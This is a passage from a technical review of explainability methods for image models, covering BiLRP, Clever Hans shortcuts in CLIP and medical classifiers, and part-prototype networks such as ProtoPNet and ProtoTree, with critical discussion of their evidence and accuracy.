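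BiLRP supported this reading for a diver, since the matches linked parts of her rotating body. For a footballer taking a corner kick, however, a sizeable part of the similarity came from the corner flag behind him, and for a golfer some of it came from a small red object in the grass. An object that stays still can match itself without any invariance, so the score overstated how invariant the network was. The same problem affected two pairs of book illustrations that differed by a rotation, which matched mainly through elements at the centre or the border that had not moved.

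These few selected examples do not show how much of the score of 4.00 comes from still objects, but covering the background and recomputing the score would. Eberle and colleagues suggest combining explanations with optical flow, which estimates how each part of a picture moves, to separate the matches that should count from the others. *HiLRP* (2026) provides a related check for networks trained without labels by tracing the similarity between a photograph and its mirror image back to the pixels.

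### Chest scans matched by their annotations

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), a preprint on models trained without class labels, reports the broadest search for such effects. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the study, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work. BIFOLD describes such models as a "single point of failure" because developers build many specialised classifiers on a few of them.

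One of the models was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and their captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used its embeddings to train a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. All the positive scans came from a varied collection on GitHub, and most of the negative ones came from an older archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but its performance differed greatly between sources. It correctly classified all 45 negative test scans from the NIH but misclassified 10 of the 25 from GitHub (40%). With so few GitHub scans, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

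BiLRP showed that the learned similarity between COVID-positive scans came from text annotations that appeared in both images, not from the lungs. Heat maps for the classifier also highlighted annotations. In the negative scans, the evidence against COVID-19 came from marks in the upper right corner. The classifier often labeled GitHub's negative scans as positive because their annotations differed from those on the NIH scans, which made up most of the negative class.

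Finding the annotations with BiLRP required neither disease labels nor a record of each scan's source, whereas comparing the error rates required both. But the error rates do not prove that the annotations caused the errors. All 272 positive training scans came from GitHub, compared with 168 of the 2,720 negative ones, so any other difference between the collections, such as contrast, would also have helped the classifier separate the classes. Erasing the annotations and rerunning the classifier would directly test whether they caused the errors.

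### Logos on trucks and people with fish

Kauffmann and colleagues ran a more direct test. They compared CLIP with a supervised network, which is trained on class labels, and with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two methods that train a network to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image, such as different crops. For pairs of garbage truck images, BiLRP traced CLIP's similarity to a text logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck itself. For pairs of fish images, CLIP responded to the faces of people in the pictures, and SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded to their bodies.

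They then trained classifiers on each network's embeddings to recognise 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. They tested the truck classifiers on 400 photographs, first unchanged and then with a logo added to every one. For the fish, they compared photographs with and without people. They weighted the classes in the photographs with people so that a person's presence no longer gave away the species. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

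| Network | Trucks | Trucks with logo | Fish | Fish with people | Fish without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

Adding the logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by 4.5 points and the other networks' by at most 0.6. Other kinds of truck labelled as garbage trucks now made up 55.1% of CLIP's errors, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. This strongly confirms the explanation, because the cue changed the output in the expected direction and only in the network that BiLRP had identified.

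The evidence for the fish is weaker. Barlow Twins did clearly worse on photographs with people than on those without, but SimCLR did equally well on both. The kinds of error are more informative. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins made errors, they wrongly predicted one of the six species most often photographed with people more than 70% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the supervised network.

CLIP's similarities also depended on the people in the photographs, but its accuracy on those photographs was almost the same as the supervised network's. An explanation can therefore reveal an irrelevant cue that does little harm in a particular task.

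### Causes in the training method

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects more to the training method than to the data. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two crops of the same photograph. A person in the centre is likely to appear in both crops, so the network can match them by recognising the person and gains little from also representing the fish. A logo in the corner is often missing from one of the crops, which may be why these networks ignore it. CLIP learns to match photographs with captions, and any text or faces in a photograph often help to identify the right caption.

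This account fits the findings, but the comparison is not controlled, because CLIP also learned from different images. Training one network several times on the same images, with a different cropping method each time, would test the explanation for SimCLR and Barlow Twins.

### A defect detector that relied on fine detail

The same study examined D2Neighbors, a method that looks for manufacturing defects by comparing a photograph of a product with photographs of faultless ones. Its score is a smoothed version of the smallest squared pixel distance:

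o(x) = softmin_j ‖x − u_j‖²

where the u_j are the faultless examples. A score above a threshold indicates a defect.

Heat maps showed that much of the score came from the defects, but some came from the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a step that converts the image into a sum of wave patterns and back. The output stays the same, but the score can be divided among the waves as well as the pixels. The background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies, which represent fine detail such as wood grain or the bristles of a toothbrush.

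They tested this by changing how the photographs were shrunk before the comparison, replacing a method that kept fine noise with one that smoothed it away. D2Neighbors then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, even though the images were of better quality. Its F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.80.

For example, suppose fine detail adds 10 to every score, a defect adds 5, and the threshold is 12. A defective product scores 15. If smoothing reduces the contribution of fine detail to 6, the product scores 11 and passes inspection. A threshold of 8 would still separate it from a faultless product, which scores 6. Some of the lost performance may therefore come from an outdated threshold rather than a weaker ability to detect defects.

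The choice of distance also affects how much noise counts relative to a defect. If a defect changes one pixel by 1 and noise changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each, the noise contributes as much as the defect to a sum of squares, ten times as much to a sum of absolute differences, and a hundredth as much to a sum of fourth powers. The F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 with absolute differences and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers.

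PatchCore, which compares features from a deep network instead of pixels, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. All these figures are averages over five of fifteen products, chosen because D2Neighbors had done well on them, so they may not apply to the other ten.

### Removing feature maps and blurring images

To repair CLIP, Kauffmann and colleagues removed the feature maps in an early layer that responded most strongly to text. Removing one raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 83.8%, and removing five raised it to 85.0%, with no loss on the original photographs. Removing twenty lowered accuracy on both sets to 81.2%, so the repair depends on how many maps are removed.

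Every image was blurred before the defect detectors were trained and used. With this blurring, D2Neighbors had an F1 score of 0.93 after the resizing method changed, and PatchCore had 0.96, higher than its original 0.92.

In both repairs, removing the suspected cue restored performance, which supports the diagnoses. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the shared model, since otherwise developers have to correct the same fault in every classifier built on it. But a cue that is irrelevant for one task can be essential for another. A version of CLIP that ignores text may classify trucks more reliably, but it would probably be worse at finding photographs of a particular road sign.

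### Astronomical tables and the evidence from one pair

Eberle and colleagues also used BiLRP to support a metric they had designed. Historians wanted to know which pages in a collection of early astronomy textbooks contained the same numerical table. Even experts find this hard to judge, because printers used different fonts and layouts and might spread a table over several pages.

The "bigram network" compares pages by the pairs of neighbouring digits on them. A small convolutional network, trained on a few hundred labelled digits, produces a map for each digit from 0 to 9 showing where it appears on the page. To find the pair 25, a fixed step shifts the map for 5 sideways and takes the smaller of its value and the value in the map for 2 at each location. The result is high only where a 5 follows a 2. Adding up each pair's map over the page gives 100 numbers, and the similarity of two pages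 is the dot product of their numbers. If 30 appears three times on one page and twice on another, it adds about 6 to the score, wherever it is printed.

Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to check the metric on one pair of tables known to have the same content. The bigram network matched the correct digits, even when they were at different positions on the page. VGG-16, at layer 17, did not distinguish between different pairs of digits and relied partly on the tables' borders. They concluded that a single pair was enough to establish that the bigram network was better for this task.

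This pair shows that VGG-16 sometimes matches borders, since one example is enough to prove that a fault exists. It is much weaker evidence that the bigram network is free of faults. If a share p of all pairs has a fault, the probability that n randomly chosen pairs all look correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the 95% confidence level, one correct pair is compatible with faults in up to 95% of pairs. Ten correct pairs lower this limit to 26%, and 59 lower it to 5%.

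Even these limits assume that examples are chosen at random, but researchers usually pick them. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), for example, finds that wings bring a picture of a bee and a picture of a fly closer together, while stripes push them apart. This finding covers one pair of photographs, and only a larger sample could show whether the model generally uses stripes to tell bees from flies.

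The bigram network's design provides some extra assurance, since its fixed steps can use only the digit maps. But these maps can also be wrong. In *Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2023) found that when they trained the detector on digits alone, almost 60% of its activation on a set of annotated pages fell outside the digits, for example on letters and drawings. Adding examples without digits to the training data reduced this to 9%. Both versions classified 95% to 96% of digits correctly, so accuracy alone did not reveal the problem.

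A later test supported the conclusion from the single pair. In *Historical insights at scale*, Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2024) took 71 pages of tables of the Sun's position in the zodiac and checked whether each page's nearest neighbour in the embedding space belonged to the same group. An improved version of the bigram method scored 90%, compared with 78% for counts of single digits and 64% for VGG-16. This is an independent test of performance, but it covers only one kind of table.

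They then applied the method to all 9,793 pages with numerical tables in a collection of 359 editions printed between 1472 and 1650. The groups of similar pages included tables that divide the Earth into climate zones. Historians already knew of the ancient system of seven zones and a newer one of 24. The search also turned up a nine-zone version, which extended the old system just far enough north to include Wittenberg. The 24-zone table spread mostly in books that also printed the seven-zone one, so the new system did not simply displace the old. The metric only selected these pages, and experts drew the historical conclusions by reading them.

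In one case, an explanation showed a difference that the similarity score could not. The zodiac tables exist in two versions, one for the 16th century and one for the time of the ancient poets, with the dates shifted relative to the Sun's positions. The bigram method ignores where digits appear, so it treats the two versions as the same table. But when Eberle and colleagues displayed the BiLRP matches for the number 30, the shift between the columns was clearly visible.

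## How does a prototype network classify an image and explain its answer?

BiLRP traces a similarity score back to matching image regions after the network has computed it, whereas a part-prototype network finds the matches first and classifies the image by adding up their weighted scores. The standard example is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. To explain why it classified a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, ProtoPNet displays the bird's head next to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow from the training set. Chen and colleagues claim that such explanations are "actually used during classification". The network does use the similarity scores and their weights to classify the image, but it does not use the image patches that the user sees.

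### A predecessor with a decoder

Several of the same researchers had already built a network that compares whole images. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) used an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short vector, called an embedding, and its decoder turns such a vector back into an image. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduced 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network also stored 15 prototypes, each a vector of 40 numbers. It measured the squared distance from the image's embedding to every prototype and calculated a weighted sum of these distances for each possible digit. Because the prototypes had the same form as embeddings, the decoder could turn them into pictures.

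Training minimised a sum of four terms:

E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E penalises classification errors and R penalises poor reconstructions. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training embedding, and R₂ is the average squared distance from each training embedding to the nearest prototype. R₁ therefore keeps the prototypes close to training images, while R₂ spreads them out so that every training image has one nearby. When Li and colleagues trained the network without R₁ on computer-generated images of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like cars.

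The prototype network was almost as accurate as an ordinary convolutional network on these simple images. It classified 99.22% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for the ordinary network. On the cars, where the task was to recognise the viewing angle, the figures were 93.5% and 94.2%, a difference of one image out of 154.

A user needs the weights as well as the decoded pictures to understand a classification, because a picture alone can give the wrong idea of a prototype's role. Most prototypes had a strongly negative weight for the digit they resembled, so an image far from a prototype of a 6 lost points for class 6. But one prototype that looked like a 2 had its most negative weights for 7 and 8, at −4.82 and −4.14, compared with −2.69 for 2.

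Chen and colleagues dropped the decoder because it did not produce realistic prototype images when trained on natural photographs. They replaced the decoded picture with a patch of a real training image. They also made each prototype represent part of an image instead of the whole, so the network could match a bird's head and wing separately.

### From feature map to class score

ProtoPNet adds two small layers to a backbone, the convolutional layers of a standard image classifier. The network turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a feature map of 7 × 7 locations, each with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each prototype is a vector of the same length. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, or 2,000 prototypes.

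The network computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 locations. It converts the distances into a similarity map and keeps only the highest value:

s = max over locations of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If ε = 10⁻⁴, a squared distance of 10 gives a similarity of 0.10, 1 gives 0.69, 0.01 gives 4.61, and 0 gives 9.21. The formula strongly rewards near-exact matches, since reducing the squared distance from 0.01 to 0 raises the score as much as reducing it from a very large value to 0.01. Because the network takes the maximum, a head prototype scores the same wherever the head appears in the photograph.

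The final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to give a score for each class:

score of class k = Σ_j w_kj s_j

where s_j is the similarity for prototype j. A softmax function then converts the class scores into probabilities.

In Chen and colleagues' example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 to a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. With ε = 10⁻⁴, these correspond to squared distances of about 0.019 and 0.31. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The two prototypes then contribute

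clay-coloured sparrow: 1 × 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 ≈ 3.23

Brewer's sparrow: 1 × 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 ≈ −0.53

The two matches give the clay-coloured sparrow a score 3.76 higher than the Brewer's sparrow. If the other 1,998 prototypes contributed equally to both classes, the softmax would make the clay-coloured sparrow about 43 times as probable. If the negative weights were zero, the difference would be 2.51 and the ratio about 12. The network's confidence thus depends on the weights as well as the matches.

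### Training in three stages

The first stage trains the backbone and the prototypes together while the final weights stay at 1 and −0.5. It minimises

cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

The cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any location in a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over all training images. The separation cost, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of other classes, with a minus sign. If the closest prototype of the correct class is at a squared distance of 0.2 and the closest of another class is at 0.5, the image contributes 0.2 to the first average and −0.5 to the second. Lowering both terms brings the correct class's prototype closer to the image and moves the other class's prototype farther away.

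These costs resemble the contrastive loss, but they apply to the best-matching location instead of the whole image. The separation cost also discourages prototypes of features that several species share. If a sparrow prototype represents a plain brown wing, it will match many other birds, and each match raises the cost.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest location vector from any training image of its class. It takes over the role of R₁ in the earlier network. R₁ only encouraged prototypes to lie close to real examples, whereas projection makes each prototype equal to a vector from a training image.

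The third stage trains only the final weights. It minimises the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the absolute size of the weights between each prototype and the classes it does not belong to. Chen and colleagues added the penalty to push these weights towards zero and so avoid reasoning of the form "this is a Brewer's sparrow because it does not look like a clay-coloured one". Because everything else is fixed, the problem is convex, so the optimisation cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The three stages can be repeated.

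The penalty does not always work as intended. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) retrained ProtoPNet and could not get enough weights close to zero when they started from −0.5, so it started them from 0 instead. The trained bird classifier still had about one negative weight for every four positive ones. On a task that required naming several attributes of each animal, negative weights were almost as common as positive ones. When a network has negative weights, an explanation that lists only the matches in favour of a class would leave out part of the calculation.

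### What the projection theorem guarantees

Moving the prototypes changes every similarity score and could therefore change the classification. Chen and colleagues proved that it does not do so under certain conditions. Their theorem covers an image that the network classified correctly before projection, and it has four assumptions:

- The location closest to each prototype is the same before and after projection.
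- No prototype moves far relative to its distance from the image, and every prototype of the correct class starts fairly close to the image.
- Every class has the same number of prototypes, m.
- Each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for all others.

The limits in the second assumption depend on a number δ between 0 and 1. A prototype of the correct class at distance D from the image may move by at most (√(1 + δ) − 1)D, and D itself must be at most √(1 − δ). A prototype of another class at distance D may move by at most θD − √ε, where θ is the smaller of √(1 + δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2 − δ). For example, with δ = 0.5 and ε = 10⁻⁴, a prototype of the correct class at a distance of 0.5 may move by 0.11, and one of another class at a distance of 1 may move by 0.17.

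The score of the correct class then falls by no more than

Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and no other class's score rises by more than Δ. If the two highest scores are at least 2Δ apart, the classification stays the same.

This condition is strict. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is greater than 2 for every permitted δ, so with ten prototypes per class, Δ is always more than 10 log 2, or about 6.9. The two scores must therefore differ by more than about 13.9, so the network must assign its answer over a million times the probability of the runner-up. The theorem does not cover less confident classifications, although most of them may also stay the same after projection.

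Two of the theorem's assumptions also fit the training procedure imperfectly. One is that the weights for other classes are 0, but the first stage uses −0.5. The other is that projection moves prototypes only a little. Chen and colleagues say the cluster cost ensures this, but that cost involves only the closest prototype for each image. If a prototype is never the closest, the cost does not pull it towards any training patch, and projection may move it a long way. Measuring accuracy before and after projection is a more useful check than the theorem.

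### The calculation and the picture

After training, a user can calculate the exact class score by multiplying each similarity by its weight and adding the results, because the final layer has no constant term. This is an advantage over explaining an ordinary classifier with a heat map, which requires a rule for dividing the score among the pixels.

Projection makes the prototypes part of this calculation too. In ProtoPNet, each prototype is the vector of a training patch, and the network measures that vector's distance from the new image. In an ordinary convolutional network, a researcher can find the training patch that activates a filter most strongly and call it a prototype, but as Chen and colleagues point out, the network does not use that patch when it classifies an image.

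A separate procedure draws the patch on the photograph. It enlarges the 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the image, selects the pixels at or above the 95th percentile, and draws the smallest rectangle that contains them all. About 2,500 of the image's 50,176 pixels pass this threshold, roughly the area of two and a half grid cells. The network uses neither the enlarged map nor the rectangle for classification, so lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile would usually enlarge the rectangle but would not change the class score.

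The threshold depends on the values within one map, so the software draws a rectangle even when the best match is poor. A similarity of 0.1 can produce the same rectangle as a similarity of 6.5, so viewers need to see the score with the picture. The rectangle may also miss pixels that influenced the match, because the receptive field of a location can extend well beyond its grid cell.

*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by design, but the third depends on what the network has learned.

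Chen and colleagues found that the training patches closest to a prototype generally showed the same part of the same species. When the patches came from several classes, the prototype usually represented background, and they proposed removing these prototypes automatically. When Schlinge and colleagues applied this rule, it removed about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes. Accuracy fell from 70.2% to 69.1% on birds and from 82.6% to 81.8% on cars. They concluded that the removed prototypes had still contributed significantly, but both drops were smaller than the standard deviation of the original model's accuracy across four runs. The pruned model's prototypes also overlapped with the background about as much as before, which is stronger evidence of a problem than the drops in accuracy.

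### ProtoTree

ProtoPNet's explanation is exact but long, because comparing all the bird species involves 2,000 prototypes. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree called ProtoTree. Each branching point tests whether one prototype is present in the image. In one example, the tree identifies a scarlet tanager because the image contains a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye.

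During training, an image follows both branches to different degrees. If d is the distance between the prototype and the closest location in the feature map, the "present" branch receives a share of

p = exp(−d)

and the "absent" branch receives 1 − p. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the weight of the leaf at its end. Suppose the distances in the tanager example are 0.1 for the chest, 0.2 for the wing and 2 for the stripe. The shares are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.86, and the leaf has a weight of about 0.64. Each leaf stores a probability for every class, and the prediction is the weighted average over all leaves.

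A single path through the tree is easier to follow than this average and gives almost the same result. When Nauta and colleagues used only the leaf with the highest weight, the classification matched that of the full average for 99.9% of test images. Choosing the more probable branch at each step matched it for 98.7%. This second method checks at each step whether d is below 0.69, the value at which p is 0.5.

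The bird classifier started with 511 prototypes. Many leaves had learned nearly equal probabilities for all species, so Nauta and colleagues removed them, along with branches that were no longer needed. About 202 prototypes remained, and a path through the tree tested 8.3 of them on average.

ProtoTree projects its prototypes once, after training, by moving each one to the nearest training patch. The average distance was only 0.002, and accuracy was 82.2% both before and after projection. Projection may not be as harmless in ProtoPNet, because Nauta and colleagues attribute the small distances to the way the tree divides images between branches.

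Shorter explanations can be harder to interpret. Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the top of the tree were sometimes unclear, probably because a single patch has to divide many species into two groups. When a step depends on a prototype being absent, there is also no matching region to show the user. But the tree can make a learned bias easy to notice. One branch separated grey catbirds from black terns by checking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually appeared against sky or water.

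### Early accuracy on cropped birds

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs cropped to the bird and compared it with plain versions of the same backbones. The figures are average percentages of correct classifications over three runs:

| Backbone | Plain network | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 |
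| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 |

ProtoPNet raised accuracy with the two weakest backbones and lowered it by up to 3.5 points with the others. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the number of prototypes. Plain networks usually improve when combined too, so a fair comparison would be against a combination of plain networks.

Cropping also made the task easier, and someone has to mark the bird's position first. On full photographs, the versions with VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% accuracy, 4.4 to 5.8 points lower than on cropped ones.

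ProtoTree's 82.2% accuracy on birds is often compared with ProtoPNet's 79.2%, but the two models had different backbones. ProtoTree used a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large collection of plant and animal photographs, while ProtoPNet used a ResNet-34 pretrained on general images. On cars, where both were pretrained on general images, ProtoTree led by only 0.5 points (86.6% against 86.1%). The larger gap on birds may therefore come mainly from better pretraining rather than from the tree.

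### Where the accuracy gap stands now

Elhadri and colleagues concluded that part-prototype models still could not compete with ordinary networks on predictive performance. But published figures are hard to compare because researchers often copy them from studies with different set-ups. For example, *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lists ProtoPNet's 79.2% accuracy on birds as a ResNet-50 result, although that figure matches the one Chen and colleagues reported for ResNet-34.

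Schlinge and colleagues avoided this problem by retraining three models with the same backbone and data. On cropped bird images, ProtoPNet reached 70.2% accuracy. ProtoPool, in which classes share prototypes, reached 67.3%, and PIP-Net, which learns prototypes by matching altered versions of an image, reached 74.0%. On cars, the three models reached 82.6%, 83.3% and 85.8% respectively. PIP-Net was the most accurate on both datasets under these conditions, but all three models can achieve higher accuracy. Only about half of the images were available for training, and the researchers expected their set-up to reduce accuracy. They also did not include a network without prototypes, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using them.

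A comparison with plain backbones comes from Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*. Their model leaves the backbone unchanged and learns a codebook of prototypes without using class labels. Each location vector in the training images pulls the prototype closest to it in angle a little nearer. A final layer with no negative weights then connects the prototypes to the classes. In the table, each cell gives the accuracy of the plain backbone followed by that of ProtoQuant, in per cent:

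| Backbone | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.5 / 82.5 | 89.0 / 88.2 | 89.0 / 88.0 | 92.8 / 95.4 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 88.4 / 87.6 | 92.4 / 92.6 | 92.0 / 91.2 | 97.1 / 97.0 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.9 / 86.9 | 89.9 / 91.0 | 89.8 / 89.8 | 96.4 / 95.0 |

The largest loss was 2 points, and ProtoQuant sometimes did better than the plain network. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 varied classes, ProtoQuant lost 3.0 points with ResNet-50, 1.3 with a large ConvNeXt and 0.6 with a transformer. InfoDisent, an earlier prototype model, lost 13 points with ResNet-50. So Elhadri and colleagues' conclusion is too pessimistic for the newest models, at least on these benchmarks.

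ProtoQuant's accuracy partly depends on using many prototypes. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten prototypes with the largest weights for each class, accuracy with ConvNeXt-Tiny on birds fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further training brought it back to 86.1%, so shortening the explanations lowered accuracy by about 1.7 points. Unlike ProtoPNet, ProtoQuant does not project its prototypes. Each one settles near the average of the vectors assigned to it, and the training patches shown to the user are its nearest neighbours, not the prototype itself.

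The most accurate recent model is IsoPartFormer, which Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) presented in *Keeping Parts Honest*. This transformer divides the object into six parts and processes each part without access to the rest of the image. It then compares the parts and pairs of parts with prototypes for each class. The model classified 91.9% of birds correctly and averaged 94.3% over 11 data sets. The best earlier part-based model in the comparison reached 89.2% and 93.7%.

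Some of this lead comes from IsoPartFormer's much larger backbone. With a backbone the same size as the earlier model's, it reached 90.7% on birds but averaged only 93.0%. The comparison does not include plain backbones, but Tomczyk and colleagues did test their model without restricting what each part can access. The restriction lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points across birds, aircraft and cars.

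The restriction is there because a transformer mixes information from the whole image into the vector at each location. A transformer version of ProtoPNet classified 82.9% of bird images correctly, but only 42.6% when it had to process each explained region separately.

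## How do prototypes relate to heat maps and feature visualisation?

ProtoPNet compares every location of a feature map with stored vectors. Many ordinary convolutional classifiers do the same, but their stored vectors are called class weights instead of prototypes. In these networks, a class activation map, which shows how much each location adds to a class score, is a similarity map for one class weight vector. Because the mathematics is shared, researchers can identify exactly what a prototype network changes and can find prototypes in a network after ordinary training.

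### A class activation map is a similarity map

Consider a network that averages its last feature map over all N locations and then applies a linear layer. Let z(u) be the vector at location u and w_c the weights of class c. Apart from a constant term, the class score is

S_c = w_c · (1/N) Σ_u z(u) = (1/N) Σ_u w_c · z(u)

The network averages the features over all locations and then multiplies by the class weights w_c, but multiplying first and then averaging gives the same result. The values w_c · z(u), where z(u) is the feature vector at location u, form the class activation map. Treating w_c as a prototype and comparing it with every location by dot product would give the same values. *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation* (2022) applies this interpretation to networks that label every pixel. In its view, the final layer learns one prototype per class, but training doesn't consider how well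 that prototype represents the class.

ProtoPNet would project such a vector onto a real training patch. Ordinary training has no such step, so w_c may not resemble any patch. For example, if the last convolutional layer outputs no negative numbers, a weight vector with a negative entry cannot equal the embedding of any image region. *A Deep Positive-Negative Prototype Approach to Integrated Prototypical Discriminative Learning* (2025) notes that class weights usually differ from the class centres in the embedding space, and proposes training a single vector to serve as both.

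The network's probabilities do not uniquely determine its weights either. Suppose an image has two locations with vectors (4, 0) and (0, 2), and the weights are (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. The map for A is then 4 at the first location and 0 at the second. Adding (0, 3) to both weight vectors raises both class scores by 3, so the probabilities stay the same, but the map for A becomes 4 and 6, and its brightest location is now the second. Subtracting B's map from A's gives 4 and −2 in both cases, so the difference between two classes' maps is a safer explanation of why the network preferred one class.

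### When distance and dot product rank locations alike

ProtoPNet measures squared distance, which expands to

‖z − p‖² = z·z − 2z·p + p·p

For one prototype, p·p is the same at every location. If all the location vectors have the same length, z·z is constant too, so distance and dot product rank the locations alike. Otherwise the rankings can differ, as they can for whole embeddings. Take p = (0.3, 0.3) and two locations with vectors (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9). The dot products are 0.18 and 0.54, so the second location ranks higher because its activations are stronger. The squared distances are 0 and 0.72, so the first ranks higher because it matches p exactly. Chen and colleagues end ProtoPNet's convolutional layers with a function that keeps every entry between 0 and 1, which limits the differences in length but does not remove them.

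If the network compares all classes with the same vector z, the z·z term in the squared distance cancels, as it does in prototypical networks. *Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2023) treats the result as an ordinary linear classifier. ProtoPNet does not reduce to a linear classifier in this way, because each prototype can match a different location and a logarithm transforms the distance before the final layer.

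### Maximum, distance and projection

ProtoPNet takes the maximum of each similarity map instead of the average. A map with the values 6, 0, 0 and 0 has a higher maximum but a lower average than a map with 2 at all four locations. Because the maximum comes from a single location, an explanation can point to the location that determines the whole similarity score. A heat map of the full similarity map also includes values from the other locations, which have no effect on the score.

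Zhou and colleagues compared average pooling with max pooling in ordinary classifiers. Accuracy was similar, but average pooling located objects better. A likely reason is that every part of an object can raise an average, so training tends to make the whole object bright in the heat map.

ProtoPNet bases similarity on distance instead of a dot product, so its similarity has a known peak, where z equals the prototype p. A dot product has no upper limit, since doubling z doubles it, so a search for the strongest response tends towards extreme activations.

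After projection, the training patch that a prototype comes from is at distance zero from the prototype, so no synthetic image can produce a stronger response than the real image containing that patch. Other images may produce an equally strong response, because different images can have the same vector at some location.

Chen and colleagues argue that class activation maps show only which parts of an image a network uses, whereas ProtoPNet also shows similar cases. The derivation makes this difference smaller, because an ordinary classifier also compares locations with a stored vector, although that vector has no corresponding picture. *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well* (2023) partly addresses this by replacing the class weights with the centres of clusters of local features. It averages the cosine similarity maps for the object's clusters and subtracts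 those for the background. The resulting maps can include parts of an object that several classes share, which class weights may ignore, but they no longer add up to the class score.

### Synthetic images against real ones

For a unit in an ordinary network, a synthetic image and the photographs that activate the unit most can give quite different impressions of what it detects. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested which was more useful to people. They showed participants images that activated a unit very strongly and very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more.

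In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with real ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with real images. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay participants.

This is good evidence for using real examples, but the task favours them. The new images were also photographs, and each pair came from opposite extremes of the unit's response, so participants could often succeed by noticing a general resemblance. Borowski and colleagues reply that they intended to measure the best performance people could achieve, and that people mostly want to know how networks handle natural images.

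The advantage disappeared in a harder task, in which people had to identify which part of an image causes a unit's response, not just recognise what the unit responds to. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed online participants two versions of a photograph, each with a different place covered, and asked which would activate the unit more strongly. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with real images and other alternatives, and 60% with no examples. Either kind of example added only about seven percentage points to what people could guess from the photograph alone.

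MACO, a later method for generating synthetic images, keeps the strengths of an image's frequencies at typical values and optimises only their arrangement. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people predicted a network's behaviour better with MACO than with the method Borowski and colleagues had tested, but the comparison did not include real images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found that neither larger models nor more training data made single units easier to interpret.

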